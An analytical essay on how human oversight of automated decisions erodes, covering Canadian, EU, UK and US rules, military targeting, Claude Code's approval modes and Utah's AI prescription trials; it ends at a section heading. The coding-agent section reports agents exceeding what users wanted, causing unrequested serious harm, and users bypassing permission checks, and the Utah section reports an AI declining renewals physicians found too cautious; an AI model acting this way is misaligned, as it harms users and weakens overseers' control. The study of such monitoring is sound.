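Another 41 questions cover safeguards, such as consultations, audit trails and privacy measures. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for these questions, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. Suppose a benefits system scores 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%, and the system may then refuse benefits without a human. Any system with a raw score between 51% and 59% can drop a level this way.

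The safeguards may be real improvements, but under the discount an audit trail counts as a partial substitute for a human decision-maker. A human might prevent a wrongful refusal, while an audit trail helps someone reconstruct it later.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which one is correct. A team that hasn't investigated a risk may therefore get a lower level than one that has found it. Europe's aviation regulator, by contrast, counted missing evidence against the change to one-pilot cruising.

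Departments could grade their systems too low, but it is harder to establish that they do. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put one system with 30 risk points at Level I, which meant no human decision, peer review or public notice. That level may well have been correct. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores from such tools can create new risks if people misread them or lack guidance. This is a reason for caution about the scores, but not evidence that they are biased downwards.

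Early compliance was poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. Canada has since published a register of government AI. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 systems in it and found that 86% were for internal use. They conclude that the register obscures how much discretion staff have when using the systems. The fields they list include a system's users, capabilities and data sources, but not its impact level. A better test would be to have independent assessors rescore a sample of systems and count how often they chose a higher impact level than the department did.

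Comparing levels over time would also need care, because the score is a percentage of the possible points. Suppose a system earned 75 of 145 points, or 52%. If a new questionnaire adds 24 possible points and the system earns 6 of them, its score falls to 81 of 169, or 48%, and it drops from Level III to Level II because the government asked about more risks.

### Europe's rule and the token human

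European law starts by prohibiting certain automated decisions rather than by grading levels of human control. In 1978, France banned administrative and private decisions based only on automated profiles of people, and a 1995 EU directive took up the idea. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Rödl & Partner's *France* (2025) gives examples of such decisions, including refusing a loan and denying a promotion. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it.

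The word "solely" creates a loophole. If loan software rejects 200 applicants and a clerk clicks "confirm" 200 times, the lender can say that a human made every decision. European data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole. Under their guidelines, Article 22 doesn't apply if a reviewer weighs other factors as well as the software's recommendation, but a "token gesture" isn't enough (summarised in Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance*). As with the bank's analyst, though, it is hard for an outsider to tell real review from a token gesture.

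Organisations can also avoid the limits by saying that their software only prepares the decision. *When is a decision automated* reports that the British Home Office defended a tool it used to sort visa applications as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But sorting can affect the result if officers expect to refuse the applications in one pile. Canada's directive avoids this dispute by explicitly covering software that sorts applications by criteria the machine has set.

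### When a credit score is a decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited the second way out. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It gave her only general information about its method and said lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

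This argument would have left her with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would have been outside Article 22 because it only produced a number. The lender might also have been outside it because an employee signed the refusal, and in any case the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the number.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The test depends on how much the score influences the result, so a clerk's signature is no longer enough to show that the decision wasn't automated.

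The court didn't ban credit scores, since the three exceptions still apply. It also didn't define "strongly". If clerks refuse 198 of 200 applicants with low scores, the score almost certainly counts as a decision. If they refuse 140, it is harder to say. *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA* (De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024) asks in its subtitle whether the law has taken one step forward and two steps back. The judgment was a step forward at least on the scope of Article 22, because it brought in decisions that companies had treated as exempt.

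### The UK reverses the default

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its data protection provisions are now all in force, according to *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

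Under the old rule, an organisation needed one of the three exceptions before it could make a significant decision without a human. Now it can generally do so on the same legal grounds it would use for other personal data. It has to tell the person, let them respond, and let them contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* notes that strict limits remain for "special category" data, such as information about health and ethnicity.

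For other data, the Act repealed the prohibition on fully automated decisions but kept the safeguards. Human review can now wait until after the decision, and is required only if the person affected asks for it. This puts the human out of the loop, like the bank employee who unblocks a payment when a customer rings two days later.

If a human reviews automated decisions only on request, the number of mistakes they see depends on how many people ask. Suppose software rejects 1,000 job applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and one in ten of those 50 asks for a review. The reviewer sees five of the mistakes, and the other 45 stand. If a human had to make every decision, they would see all 50, though they might not catch them all.

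The government argued that the old rule was confusing and deterred organisations from using automation that would have helped people. The first claim has some support. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* says that many automated decisions involved some human intervention and so fell outside the old rule. The Act now defines a decision as solely automated if no human has "meaningful" involvement in it, which writes the rule against token human involvement into law. Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group replied that the change removes a protection from people who may never learn that they had grounds to complain.

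Stevens & Bolton date the ICO's draft guidance on the new rules to 31 March 2026. In a recruitment example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiter who goes through every candidate's scores and CV before deciding is meaningfully involved, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply. But if software rejects 700 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the other 300, the 700 rejections are still fully automated.

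Many employers apparently hadn't realised this. The ICO spoke to 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the necessary safeguards, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. If employers already weren't following the prohibition, repealing it changed less in practice than in law. But the finding is equally a reason to enforce the old rule, and it doesn't show whether the software chose good candidates.

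The Act also makes later changes easier by letting ministers issue regulations that define when human involvement counts as meaningful. Both houses of Parliament must approve these regulations but can't amend them. Ministers can't use them to rewrite the list of safeguards, but if they decided that a ten-second glance was meaningful, many decisions would no longer need those safeguards.

### Two bills in Brussels

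In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of bills that would amend many of the EU's digital laws. The bill on data protection would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed if one of the three exceptions applies.

The proposed change to Article 22 seems to be mainly one of tone, since the court had already treated the article as a prohibition with exceptions. The change to the contract exception matters more. An online lender that relies on this exception must currently show that automation is necessary, and regulators don't consider it necessary if a clerk could reasonably make the decision. Under the proposal, it wouldn't matter whether a human could have made the decision, so a lender could automate credit decisions much more easily without asking for consent.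 The Commission presented this as a clarification, but it would narrow the limits on automated decisions.

The other bill, which amends the EU's AI Act and an aviation regulation, has progressed further. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) records the bill's approval on 16 June 2026. The bill does not amend the GDPR, so the vote left Article 22 unchanged.

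Its main effect on human control is to delay Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 14 mostly doesn't require a person to approve each decision, though two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. It therefore allows a human on the loop in many cases where Canada would require one in the loop.

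The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 for most of these uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The agreed bill delays those dates to 2 December 2027 and August 2028, but does not change the text of Article 14.

The Commission argued that companies couldn't comply yet because the technical standards they needed were late. In its proposal, in a French version published by the Sénat, it promised to maintain "the highest standards" in promoting the EU's values. Late standards are a good reason for a delay, since a company can't easily prove that its oversight is effective without an agreed test. Civil society groups saw the proposal as a retreat from fundamental rights under pressure from industry.

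The critics have a point about one group of systems, those already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. The Act generally exempts them unless someone later makes significant changes to their design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable. Under the new one, which starts the duties 16 months later, a private employer could keep using the tool indefinitely without Article 14 applying. Only public authorities have a later deadline for bringing old systems into line.

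Even without a delay, Article 14 might not achieve much. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws pay too little attention to the quality of oversight and to the overseers' place in the organisation. The checklist that the EDPS published for EU institutions in May 2026 is broader than Article 22 and covers systems with "limited or no human intervention".

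### A new president, a new memorandum

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, but the White House budget office sets rules for how federal agencies use AI, and in March 2024, under President Biden, it issued memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had to identify the decisions that AI wasn't allowed to make without additional human oversight. If a system affected people's rights, the agency also had to tell people about decisions against them, give them a way to have a human reconsider them, and let them opt out of the AI where practicable. Agencies that couldn't comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system or get an extension or waiver.

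President Trump ordered a revision of the memorandum on 23 January 2025. M-25-21 replaced it on 3 April, narrowing the requirements but keeping several of them. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. But the minimum practices no longer include the opt-out or the duty to notify people of adverse decisions. Agencies also got another year to comply.

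The new memorandum preserves the right to appeal, but people are less likely to use it if they don't know that software helped to refuse their claim. The administration called the old rules a bureaucratic barrier to using AI. That may be true of some of the paperwork, but it is a weaker argument against telling people that software was involved.

### Slope, learning or a change of government?

The written rules in the UK and the United States moved towards less human control. In the EU, the AI bill postponed a new duty, but the SCHUFA judgment broadened one that already applied. Canada's rules moved towards more human control, although departments could still shift systems into a tier with less of it if they learn how to keep their scores on the scoring tool below 51%.

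The UK's current rule comes closest to one that the original lawmakers would have rejected. The lawmakers who adopted the GDPR chose to prohibit fully automated decisions with three exceptions, and the UK now permits most of what they prohibited. Their reasons went beyond error rates. When the Commission proposed the 1995 directive's version of the rule, it worried that decision-makers would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and abdicate responsibility. More accurate software wouldn't solve that problem and might make it worse.

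A change of government explains the American revision better than a slippery slope does. A president with different priorities replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, and the next president could replace M-25-21 in turn. M-24-10 didn't make its replacement more likely by getting officials used to automation or by creating an industry that wanted more of it.

This explanation doesn't work for the UK. In 2021 a taskforce appointed by a Conservative government recommended abolishing Article 22. Most respondents to a consultation opposed abolition, so the government proposed to relax the article instead. Its bill lapsed at the 2024 election, and the new Labour government passed a very similar reform. The proposal to abolish the rule may have made relaxing it look moderate, as an expensive camera makes a mid-range one look sensible in the experiment Volokh describes. Brexit mattered at least as much, because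 it gave British ministers the power to change the rule.

Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed to delay it in 2025. By then, her priorities had shifted towards competitiveness. The omnibus came exactly five months after the UK Act, but the timing alone is poor evidence that one relaxation encouraged the other.

None of these governments relaxed its limits on the basis of good evidence that automated decisions had become safer for the people concerned. The UK regulator's study of recruitment ended after the Act had passed and examined compliance, not accuracy. The EU delayed because standards weren't ready, a reason that doesn't depend on such evidence. Canada's draft duty to record every human override would produce some of this evidence.

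Several limits have also tightened. The SCHUFA ruling brought credit scores under Article 22, and Canada extended its directive to decisions about its own employees. The Home Office stopped using its visa tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case against it, so the case did not settle whether sorting applications counts as deciding them.

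## Does human review weaken while the written rule stays the same?

Human review can weaken without any change to the rule, and the clearest evidence comes from people who supervise AI coding agents. In a 2026 experiment, reviewers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Most other research finds that people are bad at checking automated advice, which is a different problem from review getting worse over time. In military targeting, too little is public to tell whether review has got worse.

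### How review turns into routine approval

Human review can weaken without anyone acting in bad faith. On a busy day, the bank's fraud analyst has about 14 seconds for each proposed block, and the software is right 995 times in 1,000. If a proper check takes five minutes, she would need almost 17 hours to check the 200 blocks it takes, on average, to find one mistake. If she approves everything instead, she is right 99.5% of the time.

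She also has little reason to disagree. To reject a block she has to write an explanation, and if the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the bank will ask why she overruled the software. If she approves a wrongful block, she has only done what the software recommended. After a few weeks she clicks "approve" before she has finished reading.

Her manager then sees that analysts almost always agree with the software, concludes that they have time to spare, and gives them more alerts. With less time for each alert, they agree even more often, which seems to justify another increase. Approval becomes more routine with each increase, while the rule still requires an analyst to approve every block.

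Human review can weaken faster as software improves. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) quote a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

Customers may still be better off. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the share of errors that the analyst catches falls from 80% to 10%. Wrongful blocks then fall from 1% to 0.45% of proposals, even though the analyst now contributes almost nothing. Results can therefore improve even when review is hollow, but the bank has no working check if the software starts to fail.

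### Rules that assume people can do the checking

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised that a human keeps discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". The policies rarely cited evidence that people could provide this oversight, and those that cited research usually expressed doubts.

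Green's evidence on human review is discouraging. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Frequent disagreement with software doesn't prove that review is good either. American judges regularly overrule risk assessment software, but often to detain defendants whom it would release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

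Green does mention a case where review helped. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the software's errors. One likely reason is that they also had the original report about the family, so they could judge the case without relying on the score.

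Green concludes that oversight rules create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because a human signs off on its output, then blame that human when something goes wrong. This is a strong criticism of the rules, but it doesn't show that human review weakens while the rule stays the same. Most of the studies he cites measured people's performance at one time, so they can't show that London's police were once more careful. His sample also isn't representative of oversight rules in general, since ten of the 41 documents concern controversial risk assessment tools in the United States.

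### Do trained reviewers do better?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

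People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because they include people who switched to a correct answer. If a little knowledge does make people more trusting, giving reviewers a one-hour introduction to AI might do more harm than good. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to levels of experience, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern.

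In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where anyone who looked carefully could find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds. Counting just the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

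The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the advice came from a fully tested source as when it came from one still in testing. The description of the source made almost no difference to the comparison group.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is probably too high. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 easy rounds in which cadets had AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). The 45% therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

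Too much distrust is still dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

Training may explain the cadets' results, but the study can't establish this. The cadets were already better at the task before they received any advice, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52%, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI received publicity. The difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. A larger limitation is that each person completed only ten rounds, and the cadets' whole survey took about 12 minutes, so the study can't show whether people would still resist bad advice after months in the job.

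### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known figure for review time in AI-supported targeting comes from Gaza, where the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used a system called Lavender to help identify suspected combatants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, IDF personnel reportedly considered Lavender's recommendations for 20 seconds before approving them, and treated them as equivalent to human analysis.

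The IDF disputes this account. It described Lavender as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", said that its systems aid human analysis without replacing it, and called the published figures "baseless in fact". Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

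If they are right, the main human decision came before any officer looked at a name. A commander who accepts a 10% risk of misidentifying someone has made a policy choice, and an officer who then reviews each case carefully may still approve many wrong targets.

The disputed figures also show how volume limits review. One of them is a list of 37,000 potential targets. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, it would take 18,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work, so an army would need many reviewers to give each person that much thought.

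The American figures cover speed but not human review. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used targeting software called the Maven Smart System to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, the software reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

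Faster collection could give officers more time to think about each target, or let them attack more targets with the same amount of thought or less. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emphasises speed and advantage. In *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, Lee (2026) quotes him telling senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and listing "targeting cycles" among the uses of AI. None of this breaches Directive 3000.09, which sets no minimum time for human judgment.

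Congress heard criticism of this approach on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval might not be enough to ensure control. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None was a serving Pentagon official, so the hearing was unlikely to establish how long American officers spend on a target.

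Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, have since suggested what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. To test whether human review has weakened under an unchanged rule, Congress would need to know how long officers typically spent on a proposed target and how often they rejected one, before and after the software arrived.

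More time doesn't help if all of an officer's information is wrong in the same way. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was in one place. He authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos wants humans to keep making lethal decisions, but he thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have helped him. Software that combines every source into one recommendation with a confidence score could instead hide disagreements between the sources from the officer.

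### Approval settings for coding agents

The data on AI coding agents is much better because their makers can record every approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It can fix a bug, but also delete a database or publish a password. The settings below determine which of its actions need a person's approval.

| Setting | What happens before a command runs | Where the human is |
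|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The user approves or rejects it | In the loop |
| Allow rules | Types of command that the user has listed run at once, and the agent asks about others | In the loop for unlisted commands |
| Auto mode | A second AI system checks risky types of command and blocks those it considers dangerous | On the loop if the user is watching, otherwise out of it |
| Bypass permissions | Nothing, because every command runs | On the loop if the user is watching, otherwise out of it |

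Claude Code originally asked for approval every time by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. At that point, users were accepting 93% of prompts. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

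Many users had also stopped answering prompts. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Many of these rules let any Python program run, which is almost the same as allowing everything, since Python programs can delete files too. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

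An earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic described this as a "steady accumulation of trust". It added that some of the change may come from users adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves, in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

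This is migration as well as hollowing, because users who choose automatic approval have moved to a looser tier. Individual users may have changed less than it appears. People who dislike the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been more trusting from the start.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic responded with auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and small-team plans in August 2026. In this mode, a checking system sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

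To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved the command, nothing harmful ran.

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Adding a typical human reviewer to auto mode would have raised its total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode had missed.

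The fall from 17% to 5% over a session is the most direct evidence of hollowing, since the testers' task and instructions stayed the same. But testers who answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Randomly assigning the planted command to an early or late prompt would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't describe how it chose when to plant the command. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't destroy anything they cared about. People probably read more carefully when their own files are at risk.

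Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, perhaps according to how risky the task was.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more work done. But in an earlier test, its own engineers found that the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. They wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August experiment compared the software with typical reviewers, so it doesn't contradict them.

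### Better supervision or fading attention?

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps, but they also interrupt the agent more. According to Blockchain News, new users interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that these users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. So people may be moving from approving each step to supervising effectively, checking less of the work but still stepping in when something goes wrong.

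Rejection rates for plans also support this reading. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. People evidently disagree when the question is worth their attention. But a user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong design, so a high rejection rate doesn't mean that users would notice a dangerous command.

The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence than it seems. A user who approves each step can reject a bad command at the prompt, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Some of the increase may therefore be interruptions replacing rejections. Turns may also contain more actions as users let the agent work for longer. Suppose a new user's turn has 10 actions and an experienced user's has 30. If the new user interrupts 5 times per 100 turns and the experienced user 9 times, their rates per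 1,000 actions are 5 and 3. Supervision per action would have fallen even though the published rate had almost doubled.

Users' attention to individual prompts is probably fading, given the planted commands and the 97% approval rate. We don't yet know whether experienced users make up for this by supervising well. A company could find out by following the same users over several months and taking the measurements below.

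| Measurement | If users are supervising effectively | If attention is fading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | Stays level or rises with experience | Falls with experience |
| Override rate | Falls only as far as the agent's error rate does | Falls further than the error rate |
| Review time | Longer for risky actions than for routine ones | Equally short for both |
| Timing of interruptions | Mostly before harm occurs | Mostly after harm occurs |

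As with the bank's analyst, planting errors is the most informative measurement. A study would need only about 100 planted commands each for new and experienced users to detect a fall from 17% to 5% about four times in five. The company should also plant errors in sessions with automatic approval, where users have to notice the problem without a prompt.

Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that users became careless, that the agent improved, or that Anthropic counted different groups of users. Review time is most useful for identifying the worst cases. Someone who approves a 40-line command in one second hasn't read it, but someone who takes a minute may have been doing something else.

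### The five questions

Human control over coding agents has decreased through both migration and hollowing. Armed forces are targeting faster, but outsiders have no earlier review times for comparison, so they cannot tell whether officers exercise less judgment than they used to.

An army would probably have refused an explicit proposal to spend only 20 seconds considering a target before approving it, and the IDF's denial suggests that it wouldn't defend such a practice in public. Anthropic's original objection to running without approval was about safety, and it named the option "dangerously skip permissions". An automatic check that works well could answer that objection, but no automatic check, however accurate, would satisfy someone who thinks a person should authorise every change to a company's systems.

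Coding agents are the clearest case of hollowing leading to a boundary change. Frequent prompts led people to approve by habit, which weakened human review so much that software could easily outperform it, and this helped justify a new default. Something similar could happen in targeting if a ministry measured the performance of overloaded officers and concluded that their approval was unnecessary. The ministry would learn more by also testing officers who have enough time to do the job.

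The evidence for auto mode is stronger than that for most of the changes to road and drone rules, because Anthropic tested the old and new arrangements on the same dangerous commands. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, but the evidence for that step is less convincing because the published figures cover only Claude Code. No comparable test of officers doing targeting work is public.

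Some checks on coding agents have also become stricter. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let any program run, and if people who used to bypass permissions accept the new default, software now checks their agent. The agent may ask the user for permission after a block, but most commands in auto mode run without anyone approving them.

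## What makes a tier of human control hold?

A tier of human control is most likely to hold when loosening it needs approval from someone who gains nothing from the change and who relies on evidence that the change's supporters can't easily shape. Each safeguard works against only some of the mechanisms that erode a rule, so a rule-maker has to know which one threatens the rule. An expiry date, for example, does little about money already spent. If a law allowing Volokh's plain street cameras lapses after five years, the city has still paid for the cameras, and people who want to save money will still want to get the most out of them.

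### Limits that the next majority can't remove

A precommitment is a limit that later decision-makers can't easily remove. If the constitution ruled out face recognition, for example, the moderates in the camera vote could safely support plain cameras. Volokh therefore calls such limits "regulation-enabling". He thinks the US Constitution worked partly by reassuring people who feared that a small federal government would become a powerful one. It became powerful anyway, but he thinks the limits probably slowed the change.

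A city can also make the later step expensive on purpose, for instance by buying cameras that don't work with face recognition software. The savers then have no reason to switch sides, and face recognition gets 42% of the vote instead of 60%.

A rule protected by a precommitment can be challenged soon after the precommitment ends. While EU law bound the UK, no British government could repeal Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions. In the first year after EU law stopped binding the UK, a taskforce recommended abolishing the article.

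A higher law also needs someone to enforce it. State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its requirements to allow a trial, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

A firm limit can also lead, step by step, to broader ones. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, Volokh warns that a constitutional right to own guns might first make modest gun controls easier to accept, then gradually lead judges or voters to undo those controls. Similarly, a right to a human decision on serious matters could make people more willing to automate minor ones, until courts extended the right to minor matters too.

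### Does the nuclear line hold because it is clear?

Governments have made their firmest commitments to human control over nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. A US defence law passed the next month sets out a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order. But the joint statement is not a treaty, and the law does not prohibit anything.

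According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's 2026 draft would add a ban on AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had sought in 2023.

The line between human and automated control of nuclear launches is fairly clear, but few people want to cross it. Presidents have no backlog of launch decisions to clear and no commercial pressure to decide faster. The main reason to automate a launch would be fear that an enemy's first strike could kill a country's leaders before they could respond.

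Rules that more people want to cross are a better test of whether clarity makes a rule hold. The FAA requires pilots to keep their drones in sight, and it is usually obvious whether they can, yet the agency has granted thousands of exceptions because companies wanted longer flights. The two-pilot rule for airliners is just as clear, and it has held against manufacturers' proposals, partly because Europe's regulator required supporters to prove that the change would be equally safe. Clarity makes a crossing easier to notice, but where demand is strong, someone still needs the authority and a reason to refuse.

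Part of the nuclear line is less clear. A ban on automated launches protects the president's formal decision but doesn't prevent hollowing. The Senate draft leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Suppose software assesses a warning of attack, chooses the targets and gives the president one plan and eight minutes to decide. The president would still make the decision to launch, so the ban on automated launches might not apply, but the president would have little time to question anything the software had done.

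### Utah's evidence gates

An evidence gate lets a system move to a looser tier only after it meets a set standard. Utah is testing one on prescription renewals. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for limited trials, signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in October 2025. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. The software then approves a renewal of up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances.

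The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review for AI prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the physician checks each one afterwards. After that, physicians review only 5–10% of renewals each month.

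The agreement specifies what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The number 250 measures experience, so a system can reach it while performing badly. Two later agreements were more specific.

| Company | Task | Condition for ending advance review | Review after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 common drugs | 250 patients; no pass mark in the original agreement | All renewals for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
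| Legion Health | Renewing some psychiatric drugs | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests | All of the next 1,000, with over 99% agreement, then monthly samples |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions for acne | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops in hundreds of cases | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month |

The Legion figures come from a fact sheet by the Utah Office of AI Policy, and the Nolla figures come from the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office has also tightened its requirements for Doctronic, so each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The office must still approve each advance, and it has taken two drugs off the list.

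Seven months into Doctronic's trial in Utah, physicians were still reviewing every prescription renewal (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information instead of agreeing, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents (Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

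### What an agreement rate can hide

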